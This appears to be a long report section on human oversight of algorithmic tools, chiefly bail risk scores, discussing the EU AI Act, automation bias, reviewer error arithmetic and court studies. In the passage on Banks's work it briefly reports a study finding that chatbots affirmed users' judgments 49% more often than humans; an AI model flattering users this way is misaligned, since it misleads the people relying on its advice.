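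*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study in which four groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The study explored what overseers want from their screens, so it does not establish which approach catches the most errors.

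Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a decision can still count as automated under the SCHUFA ruling on Article 22 even when the provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties.

### One person in two roles

In many offices, the person who oversees the system also uses it to make decisions. A judge given a risk score, for example, must issue the bail order and is often the only person who could notice that the score is misleading. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they see a conflict between the two. Taking part in the process makes the decision-maker familiar with the cases, but they may lose the critical distance that oversight requires.

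Sterz and colleagues describe the conflict in a hiring department. A manager has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager cannot fully do both. A judge faces a similar problem if the court measures how quickly cases move, because resolving each doubt about a score takes time.

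Years of use can make the conflict worse. Baum and Laux note that an overseer needs some ability to assess cases independently of the system, and this ability shrinks as the overseer adopts the system's approach to risk. Giving the role to a second judge would not help much if that judge had learned from the same scores.

Baum and Laux suggest two remedies. One is to have someone else review the system at a higher level, looking at patterns across many cases. The other is to design the software to show users where their judgment departs from an independent benchmark. For example, a court could show judges how often people they had released on a signature bond later missed a hearing, grouped by risk score. They describe both as ways to reduce the tension, and neither removes it.

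### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues try to explain what makes an overseer effective at all. They propose four conditions, and a person must meet every one of them:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, as does a workplace where managers ignore the overseer's objections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough to recognize a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
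- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the power to override the system against highly ranked applicants of color.

The first three are roughly what philosophers require before they hold someone morally responsible for an outcome. So if an organization leaves out one of them, its overseer is ineffective, and it would also be wrong to blame that overseer for the result.

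The abilities in Article 14 match the first three conditions fairly well, but Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to the fourth. An overseer could have all five abilities and prefer not to use them. Ordinary office rules may encourage this. If a court requires a written report only when a judge overrides the system, a judge who suspects an error may let the error stand to avoid the paperwork. Hayes's original bill in Virginia would have avoided this by requiring a reason either way.

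Gaube and colleagues break the task down further. To monitor a system, the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and the circumstances must allow the action. Kevin Baum co-wrote both this framework and the one by Sterz and colleagues, so the agreement between the two frameworks is not independent confirmation.

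In the hospital example, the judge can correct the error only if five steps succeed. The records have to reach the court, and the judge has to notice them among the other papers, understand that the formula counted the missed dates regardless of the reason, be willing to depart from the printout, and have time to do so before the next hearing. If each step succeeded in 80% of cases, independently of the others, the judge would correct only about 33% of such errors.

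### How the Act handles automation bias

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias by name. It mentions no others, although people can also err in the opposite direction through what psychologists call algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

Providers need only enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a company might think a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree. They think that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. This reading is reasonable, but no court has adopted it.

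Many causes of the bias are also outside the provider's control. A software company can redesign a confusing screen, but it cannot control how many hearings a judge has in a morning or how tired the judge gets. The deployer is responsible for those matters, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers should also address the causes they control.

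Proving that the bias affected a particular decision would be difficult. Psychologists usually need many decisions to detect a bias, and rerunning a past process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that expert witnesses would have to rely on records such as the time an overseer spent on each case.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider worried about automation bias could design a system that makes overseers too suspicious of its advice. They infer from the Act's focus on this one bias that lawmakers consider it worse to follow bad advice than to reject good advice. The person concerned may disagree, such as a defendant who has to post cash bail because a judge distrusted a tool that rightly recommended release.

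### When review adds errors

Simple arithmetic shows when overcorrection outweighs the benefit of review. Suppose a system recommends one of two outcomes, such as release or detention, and a reviewer accepts or overturns each recommendation. Three numbers matter:

- *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns.
- *f* is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overturns.

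Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is *e* × (1 − *d*), the errors the reviewer misses, plus *f* × (1 − *e*), the errors the reviewer creates. Review therefore reduces errors only if

*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The left side is the share of cases the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share the reviewer changes from right to wrong. Since every override in a yes-or-no decision does one or the other, review helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

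Consider 1,000 invented recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and two reviewers who each go through all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Right recommendations overturned | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Total overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that remain | 140 + 40 = 180 | 180 + 80 = 260 |

Following the software every time would leave 200 errors. Reviewer A leaves 180, and Reviewer B leaves 260. Both override the system 100 times, so an inspector who knew only the override rate could not tell them apart. Reviewer B does no better than someone who overturns every tenth recommendation without reading it.

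The formula also shows why a general warning about automation bias may increase errors. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, in which the overseer intervenes once the evidence of a problem seems strong enough. A more suspicious overseer will act on weaker evidence, which tends to raise both *d* and *f*. If a warning led Reviewer A to overturn 45% of the wrong recommendations and 15% of the right ones, A would catch 30 more errors, but the total number of errors would rise from 180 to 230. Training A to tell good recommendations from bad ones would be more useful than only making A more doubtful.

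A more accurate system also makes it harder for a reviewer to reduce errors. Suppose the provider improves the software so that only 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and Reviewer A keeps the same habits. A now corrects 30 errors and creates 45, which leaves 115, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations. With these habits, A creates more errors than A corrects whenever fewer than about 14% of the recommendations are wrong.

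One solution is to review fewer cases. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could preselect outputs for an overseer to check. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors fall within a group of 200 borderline cases, and Reviewer A checks only those, with the same success and failure rates. A corrects 24 errors and creates six, which leaves 82 errors in total. This supports Baum and Laux's claim that a person can oversee a system well without reviewing every decision. But nobody would check the other 800 people's cases, and 20 of those people would have wrong decisions against them. Anyone who thinks each person is entitled to individual consideration will object, even though the total number of errors falls.

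The example assumes that all errors are equally bad, which is rarely true. Reviewer A's 60 corrections might spare people a week in jail while the 40 new errors lead to missed hearings that the court reschedules, or the reverse. A court would have to decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before it could use the formula to judge a reviewer. Local officials make the same choice between liberty and risk when they write a release grid.

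### How much effectiveness is enough

Critics of Article 14 can fairly object that it sets no minimum for *d*, no maximum for *f* and no required reduction in errors. Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective an overseer must be in a given setting. Baum and Laux concede that nobody has a reliable standard for "safe enough". The delayed technical standards may help, but for now deployers have no published level to meet.

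Reviewer B might have a training certificate, full authority and a good grasp of the manual, and B's 100 overrides look like evidence of independent judgment. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) observes that regulators can see whether an organization has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could take over from the system. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the point holds regardless. An inspection of procedures could approve an overseer who adds 60 errors in every 1,000 cases.

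Supporters of Article 14 can answer that a single number would not suit every use. A worker beside a factory robot may have less than a second to press a stop button, while an admissions officer can spend a day on a doubtful application. This is a good reason not to fix one value of *d* for all systems, but it makes sense in any setting to require that review remove more harm than it adds. An organization could estimate its reviewers' rates by planting known errors among their cases.

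A second answer is that nobody should expect review of single cases to catch everything. Gaube and colleagues call for at least three layers of oversight:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. In a court, this would be the judge at the hearing.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, the staff's tasks or the organization.
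- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by requiring the provider to retrain a model.

Systemic oversight can make up for weak review of single cases by reducing the number of errors that reach the reviewer. Suppose an analyst finds that many of the 200 wrong recommendations have the same cause, and correcting it cuts the number to 120. With Reviewer B still overriding the system, 196 errors would remain, slightly fewer than the original 200. If the court also stopped B from overriding the system, only 120 would remain. Good systemic oversight would therefore have to examine the reviewers as well as the software.

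Extra layers also bring problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. An analyst can correct only errors that form a pattern, and the correction usually comes too late for someone already in jail.

The argument for layers is therefore strongest where errors are frequent, similar and reversible. A wrongly graded test, for example, can be regraded. Where a mistake deprives someone of their freedom, it seems right to require a review of each case that is good enough to help, however well the other layers work.

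### The judge as overseer

The judge in the bicycle case has the power to overturn the recommendation, so the hearing meets the first of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Whether it meets the others depends on the circumstances that morning. The judge must know what the PSA leaves out and still be paying attention after a long list of hearings. The judge must also want to find errors in the printout, which is harder if a mistaken release could end up in the newspaper.

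Suppose the judge reads the hospital records and sets a signature bond. We can't tell from this one override whether the judge resembles Reviewer A or Reviewer B, even though it looks like successful oversight. The man's later conduct is only weak evidence, because most people with his score for missing court come to every hearing. He may well do the same even if the judge released him for a bad reason.

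Even a longer record, such as the Dane County judge's 232 overrides, does not show how many overrides were improvements. Somebody would have to know which recommendations were wrong, and the selective labels problem prevents this wherever the judge required cash bail. Laux and Ruschemeier argue, more fundamentally, that a court decision has no correct answer outside the legal process, and that only another legal procedure can establish that it was mistaken. An appeals court could review the man's bail order, but it would not produce a neutral list of right and wrong recommendations to score the judge against.

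The county can still learn from the judge's overrides if it records the reasons for them. If officials found that judges often discounted missed dates after seeing hospital records, they could have clerks look for such records and attach them to the printout. Judges would then have the information before the hearing, without relying on a defense lawyer to find it. People arrested later would benefit, but the man accused of stealing the bicycle would still depend on his judge asking why he had missed court.

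## The view that human oversight cannot justify a flawed system

The five views so far concern what an official does with a recommendation. Critics of human oversight start with the agency's decision to use the tool. They argue that if a tool is inaccurate, unfair or wrong for the kind of decision, no rule about the official's role can make it acceptable. Such a rule may even keep a bad tool in use, because the agency can point to the official as a safeguard.

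Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, makes the fullest case for this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

### An argument in four steps

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials are free to depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. The argument against them runs as follows:

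1. These policies rely on people to notice bad recommendations and correct them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies still let an agency use a tool once a person oversees it, so the agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool without fixing it.
4. Human oversight should therefore stop being the main safeguard, and agencies should have to justify a tool before they use it.

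Most of the argument depends on the second step. The evidence for it includes experiments that Green ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list the failures that Green collected: officials approve outputs without checking them, defer to them too much, lose skills they no longer practice, and follow or reject advice in biased ways. Time is short too. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

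Even when officials are rested and well trained, agencies often adopt a tool because they expect it to predict better than their staff, then rely on the same staff to notice when it is wrong. A judge who predicts worse than the PSA overall can still catch an error by knowing about a hospital stay that the PSA leaves out. But the judge needs some particular advantage over the tool, which the authority to overrule it does not provide.

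For the third step, Green uses *Loomis*, in which the court doubted COMPAS but still let judges consider its scores at their discretion. In another example, Detroit police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a theft. Officers were supposed to treat the match only as a lead, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

Green would replace this arrangement with "institutional oversight". The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the tool without democratic approval. Human oversight would remain where the evidence supports it.

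### What the person is for

Whether oversight works depends on its purpose, which many laws don't specify. Crootof and colleagues, all law professors, call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software is inflexible, so they add a flexible human and expect the strengths of both. They may instead get a person who is too rushed to be flexible and who makes the software's results less consistent.

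Crootof and colleagues identify nine purposes that a human may serve. The table applies them to a bail judge.

| Purpose | What it would take at a bail hearing |
|---|---|
| Correct errors, bias or a poor fit with the case | Power to change the recommendation, and information the tool lacks |
| Keep the system safe when it fails | Ability to decide bail without a score |
| Justify the decision | Understanding of the reasons behind the recommendation |
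| Respect the defendant's dignity | Time to hear him as an individual |
| Answer for the result | Real control, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand in as a sign that someone has acted | Presence |
| Slow the process down | Time before the order takes effect |
| Keep a person in work | Presence |
| Connect people with the software | Ability to explain the printout |

A judge who never improves on the PSA's accuracy may still serve another purpose by giving reasons that the defendant can challenge on appeal. Evidence that people correct errors poorly is therefore a strong objection to a law meant to prevent errors, but a weaker one to a law meant to ensure that a person answers for each decision. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the human's purpose so that others can check whether the human achieves it.

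### Three separate claims

Critics often treat three separate claims about oversight as one: that it fails to catch errors, that it shifts blame, and that it makes unacceptable tools look acceptable. Each can be true without the others. For example, a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten may still be blamed for the tenth. If the agency accepts liability for every mistake, a reviewer may escape blame even after catching none. Voters may also reject a tool no matter who oversees it.

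The claim about errors is the easiest to test. It would be false for a given tool if reviewers corrected more errors than they added, which researchers could check by planting errors. The test has to resemble the real job. If the reviewers see only the facts that the formula already used, the result is weak evidence of how a judge who can question a lawyer would perform.

### Blame for the nearest person

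*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the human closest to an accident for the failure of a system that this person barely controlled. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to the operator.

One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. A valve had jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on readings from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but kept the reactor running. Within two weeks,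 the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Crootof and colleagues point out that the law can encourage companies to involve a person in decisions, even one with no real power, because a company benefits if courts hold that person liable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes AI providers that disclaim responsibility for harm and leave it with users and contractors.

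Some evidence suggests that blame follows control, which would count against this claim. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarizes mixed findings on automated driving. In some studies, people blamed occupants who had no direct control of the car, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee the danger. In others, people held humans less responsible as automation increased, or held manufacturers and the government more responsible than they did after a crash caused by a human driver.

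Official findings can also blame more than one party. Elish's article opens with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. *What's my role?* (2024), which draws on the later court case and accident report, faults the driver for failing to watch for collisions and Uber for failing to check that its driver was paying attention.

Blaming the nearest person is sometimes fair. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether the job demanded too much of that person or gave them conflicting duties. A judge has far more control over a bail order than the safety driver had over the car, and is usually immune from lawsuits. The idea of a crumple zone therefore fits a judge's legal position poorly, but it fits their political position better, since voters angry about a mistaken release are more likely to blame the judge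 than the officials who wrote the grid.

### How a person can make a tool look acceptable

Adding a human reviewer can reduce the scrutiny a tool receives before anyone knows whether the reviewer helps. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, a US law, software that advises a doctor can avoid the approval process for medical devices if its maker intends the doctor to review the basis for its advice independently. Crootof and colleagues note that the exemption depends on the maker's intention, so it doesn't require any doctor to carry out the review. They also describe a successful lawsuit by Houston teachers against job evaluations based on a secret formula. Such a challenge becomes harder once an official takes part in the decision.

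Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate as AI's part in it grew. Adding a person could therefore make a decision seem more legitimate even if that person did nothing useful. But in the study, the source of the data affected people's views much more than who or what made the decision.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They trace the phrase to remotely controlled machines, where sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. A person who joins that circuit is literally in a loop. A system that scores loan applicants has no such circuit, because the data come from many places and the decision does not return to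 them. In everyday use, being "in the loop" just means being kept informed. A company can use the phrase in that sense while its customers assume that someone is in control.

Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the human helps train the system or make decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have on those decisions, and what evidence there is of that effect. They consider a claim of human involvement with no evident effect likely to be humanwashing. This test is useful for sales brochures but too harsh for a court that has never measured what its judges add, because the judges may have an effect that no one has measured. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Bridget Dooling, who writes on administrative law, makes the milder point that terms like "human in the loop" are sometimes a sleight of hand.

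This claim has the weakest evidence of the three. It would be false if agencies adopted the same tools just as readily without promising human oversight, and nobody seems to have compared the two cases. It is also hard to know whether the Wisconsin court would have banned COMPAS scores if it had doubted that judges could resist them. And not every regulator accepts human review as an excuse for a flawed system, as the European Commission's treatment of police reoffending scores shows.

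### The case for keeping a weak safeguard

Michigan's unemployment agency once used software called MIDAS to detect fraud. The software accused people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. An audit found that 93% of the accusations it made without human involvement were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, according to Crootof and colleagues.

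The reviewers may not explain the whole difference, since the two sets of cases may not have been alike. Still, anyone facing such software would want a reviewer, and the state later agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

The same figures support the critics' main point. A process that gets nearly half of its accusations wrong is unacceptable, even with human reviewers. Michigan could have withdrawn the software. A weak safeguard is worth having while a bad tool is in use, but it does not justify continuing to use the tool.

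Defenders of oversight can also blame poor results on poor design. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that many failures are outside the human's control and warns against making that person a scapegoat. Regulators can require more careful design than courts usually get in their printouts. According to Crootof and colleagues, US railroad rules require designers of automatic train controls to warn the operator in time to act, give reasons for automated actions, and put urgent information in the center of the operator's view.

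Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks that better screens are only part of the answer. Banks argues that professionals develop their expertise with other people, so the quality of oversight depends on three sets of relationships:

- **With colleagues.** A judge who trusts a precise-looking score may stop asking other judges about difficult cases.
- **With developers.** Judges know why people miss court, and developers need that knowledge to improve the data and the formula.
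- **With the people affected.** A defendant can supply facts that nobody else has.

Banks relies partly on a study in which chatbots affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than humans did. That finding does not apply easily to bail, because a points table does not affirm a judge's opinions. The point about affected people applies well, since the hospital records reach the judge only through the defendant and his lawyer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* similarly criticizes research on oversight for focusing on the professional, when it matters just as much whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

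The best objection to relying on prior justification is that nobody can foresee every case, such as a defendant who missed court because he was in the hospital. Demanding proof that judges handle such cases well may also undervalue a judge who would notice the reason for the absence. If such a case arises once in 500 hearings, a study of 1,000 hearings would include about two, far too few to provide that proof.

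### A threshold for the institution

Under Green's proposal, an agency must justify a tool before using it, however careful its officials are. This adds a threshold before the one for human involvement but does not replace it. Someone must still decide what the officials have to do in each case, and the agency needs evidence that they can do it.

The earlier threshold is hard to meet because the most convincing evidence about oversight comes from real decisions, and the agency cannot use the tool in real decisions until it has that evidence. It could begin with closed cases, then ask for approval of a limited trial like Dane County's, but the trial would still expose some defendants to an unproven tool.

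Democratic approval could also become a formality. County board members with a long agenda may approve a 200-page justification without reading it, just as a tired judge may approve a printout. The vote would then give a poor tool even more legitimacy than a judge's signature would. One advantage of public review is that opponents can study the justification for weeks, while a defense lawyer may have only minutes.

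### Before the bicycle case reached court

For these critics, the most important decision in the bicycle case was the county's adoption of its grid, before the arrest. Under Green's proposal, officials would have had to defend using forecasts in bail decisions, using this particular grid, and relying on judges to correct it.

The grid would be the hardest to defend because it recommends cash bail for people with high scores, a design that APPR now urges courts to drop. The judge's four minutes with the hospital records might get this man home, but they would not fix the grid. The next defendant with the same score and no good excuse would still face a recommendation that nobody had justified.

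Withdrawing the printout might change less than the critics hope, because the Dane County judge usually made the decision it recommended even without seeing it. Without the printout, a judge would still see two missed court dates and might set cash bail because of them. The county would therefore need to justify the use of cash bail, whether it comes from a grid or a judge.

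## Whether people judge for themselves after seeing an AI output

A judge who sets cash bail only because the software reported "high risk" may have given up some judgment to it, but not one who would have set bail anyway. Most of the six views depend on officials continuing to think for themselves after seeing a recommendation. Researchers have studied whether online volunteers, doctors, judges and probation officers do this.

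### Agreement and independence

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole, describes what a tool's and a judge's predictions depend on. The tool uses recorded facts, *X*, such as age and past convictions, so its prediction is *f*(*X*). The judge also uses facts the tool lacks, *U*, and is affected by noise, *ε*, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner, so the judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*).

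In the bicycle case, the hospital stay is part of *U*. A reasonable test of independence is whether *U* can still change the decision after the judge has read the printout.

Agreement rates can't show this directly. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models deference as *J*, the probability that a judge simply follows the recommendation. In the other cases the judge decides alone, and will still match the tool some of the time. If *a* is how often the judge would have matched it anyway, then

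agreement = *J* + (1 − *J*) × *a*.

Suppose officials agree with a tool in 78% of cases.

| How often they would match it unaided (*a*) | How often they simply follow it (*J*) |
|---|---|
| 78% | 0% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 40% | 63% |

The same 78% could come from officials who ignore the tool or from officials who usually follow it. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which officials decide without seeing the output, as in the Dane County trial's control group.

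*J* may also change over time. In the model, it can depend on how many cases come with a recommendation, the judge's workload and a loss of trust in the tool. A trial that shows judges a score in half of their cases could therefore underestimate how much they will defer once every case has one.

### Experiments on following the AI

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to act as officials deciding on pretrial release or government home improvement loans, and compared decisions made with and without a risk assessment. In the pretrial task, the assessment made people react more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more cautious, which cut government aid by 8.3%.

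These effects are fairly small, and the decisions in the experiment did not affect real defendants or loan applicants. The result still matters because a score is supposed to help an official estimate how large a risk is, but here it also affected how much weight people gave that risk against other aims. That weighing is the value choice that defenders of human judges most want a person to make.

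A more recent parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), measured automation bias as the rate at which participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. This measure has the weakness shown above. A more informative measure is how often people accept advice that the researchers know is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Annotating data is very different from sentencing people, but the finding about effort probably applies to such decisions too. It would matter most in offices that require paperwork only when staff override the AI.

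Automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. Among studies in which domain experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, three found much weaker bias and four found none.

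Some of the bias in these experiments may come from haste, because crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly. This is a good reason not to assume that judges will behave like crowd workers. But a judge with forty hearings in a morning also has a reason to hurry. Forecasting tasks, which include most risk assessment, may also produce more bias because they are harder, according to the survey.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people from automation bias. Bauer cites a randomized crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5% were attributable to automation bias.

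The figure is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of all their cases, so it doesn't show that AI made them worse overall. Suppose clinicians working alone make 200 errors in 1,000 scans, and with AI they make 110, of which 50 come from following bad advice. Automation bias then explains about 45% of the remaining errors, although the total has fallen by nearly half. A hospital might accept that exchange, but it is harder to accept on behalf of a defendant whose judge would have got the case right alone.

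### What helps people resist wrong advice

One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutes to lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion with a simple explanation. Others had to make their own choice first and could then revise it, had to wait for the suggestion, or had to ask for it.

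These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a court that adopted such a design might help its most careful judges most.

Explanations alone have a mixed record, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a plausible reason. Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. If checking takes as much work as doing the task, people may as well trust the AI or ignore it.

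This suggests that a useful printout would give a judge something to check in a minute, such as "High risk, with four of six points from two missed court dates." A page of statistical weights also explains the score, but a judge could only accept it without checking. In the parole experiment, explanations about fairness reportedly made decisions fairer. That result is worthwhile, but people can reach fairer decisions by following better advice, without thinking any more independently.

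Courts could adopt the decide-first design without new software by having judges write a provisional order before they open the printout. But this may make judges cling to a first impression when the tool is right. The evidence for the design also comes largely from people doing low-stakes tasks. They may have more automation bias than professionals do, so the design may help professionals less.

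### Judges who often disagree

Some evidence from real courts, however, suggests that officials do judge for themselves. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticizes researchers for assuming, without evidence, that officials rely uncritically on risk tools, when judges vary widely in how closely they follow them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that officials often override them. Their review is selective and covers mostly American research, but it draws on decisions that had real consequences.

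In Kentucky, the best-documented example, a 2011 law directed judges to release defendants without cash bail if the state's tool rated them low or moderate risk. Judges could always override this if they gave a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the *Kentucky Law Journal*'s website. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that such reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, even though the tools recommended less of it for many defendants.

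The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the early effect of Kentucky's law had disappeared by the start of 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied the change, said that judges were returning to their old habits. The Intercept also describes research showing that judges more often overrode a "moderate" score to set cash bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white. Those judges were not deferring to the software, but judges who decide independently of a tool can bring in their own prejudice as well as their own knowledge of the facts.

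Albright (2025) studied the same reform in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and found that recommendations could influence judges substantially. Kentucky's tool scored each defendant from 0 to 24. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, lists scores up to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Before June 2011, judges saw scores without any recommendation. From then on, they received a recommendation only when the score fell below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023).

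Defendants just below the cut-off had records much like those just above it, but only those below it received a lenient recommendation. Albright could therefore separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. For marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

This may be consistent with the disappointing results for the state as a whole. Albright's figure covers cases near the cut-off from 2011 to 2013, before much of the reform's effect had faded, and many defendants were never near the cut-off. The figure also measures the type of bail that judges set, and some defendants stay in jail even after a lenient decision.

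Albright's explanation also differs from automation bias. The results fit the idea that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to the official advice if a released defendant commits a crime. On this account, a judge may have independently thought all along that the defendant should go home, and the recommendation influenced only the decision, by making it safe to act on that opinion.

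Elections seem to affect judges similarly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A brief rise in the judges' trust in the algorithm is unlikely to explain this pattern.

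How often people override an AI can also depend on what it recommends. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. The judges rejected its advice for 12% of the low-risk defendants it would have released and 54% of the high-risk defendants it would have detained, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Either figure alone could give a misleading picture of how much the judges deferred to the algorithm. They may have tolerated more risk than its threshold allowed.

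### Offices where people rarely disagree

Override rates are much lower in some police and welfare offices. When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police answer questions in a system called VioGén, which calculates her risk level for further violence. The level helps determine what protection she gets. Officers can raise it if they think it is too low, but the Eticas Foundation's external audit (2022) reported that they kept the automatic level in 95% of cases.

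Poland once used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Jobcentre clerks could change the profile, but Jędrzej Niklas, writing for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. He attributed this to clerks lacking time, fearing repercussions from supervisors and believing that the process was objective.

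Low rates like these could mean that officials have stopped thinking or that the tool is usually right. In Poland, the reasons Niklas gives make the first explanation quite likely. But if VioGén were right 95% of the time, and officers corrected all its mistakes and nothing else, they would change one risk level in 20.

Which cases officials change can help show whether they are judging for themselves. If they are using what they know, they should depart from the tool's output most often where it lacks relevant information, such as when a defendant had a documented reason for missing court. Changes spread evenly across all files would suggest guesswork. If most changes happened on quiet afternoons, that would suggest staff disagree with the tool only when they have time.

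### The Dutch formula that was wrong from the start

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and courts on people suspected or convicted of crimes. Since 2018 they have used OxRec, a formula that uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate their chance of reoffending within two years. Officers applied it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined OxRec in 2025 and reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the probation service had never applied it correctly.

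The service's software had swapped two formulas, using the one for prisoners on people outside prison and vice versa. It also had the wrong value for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571, so it underestimated the risk for people with such problems.

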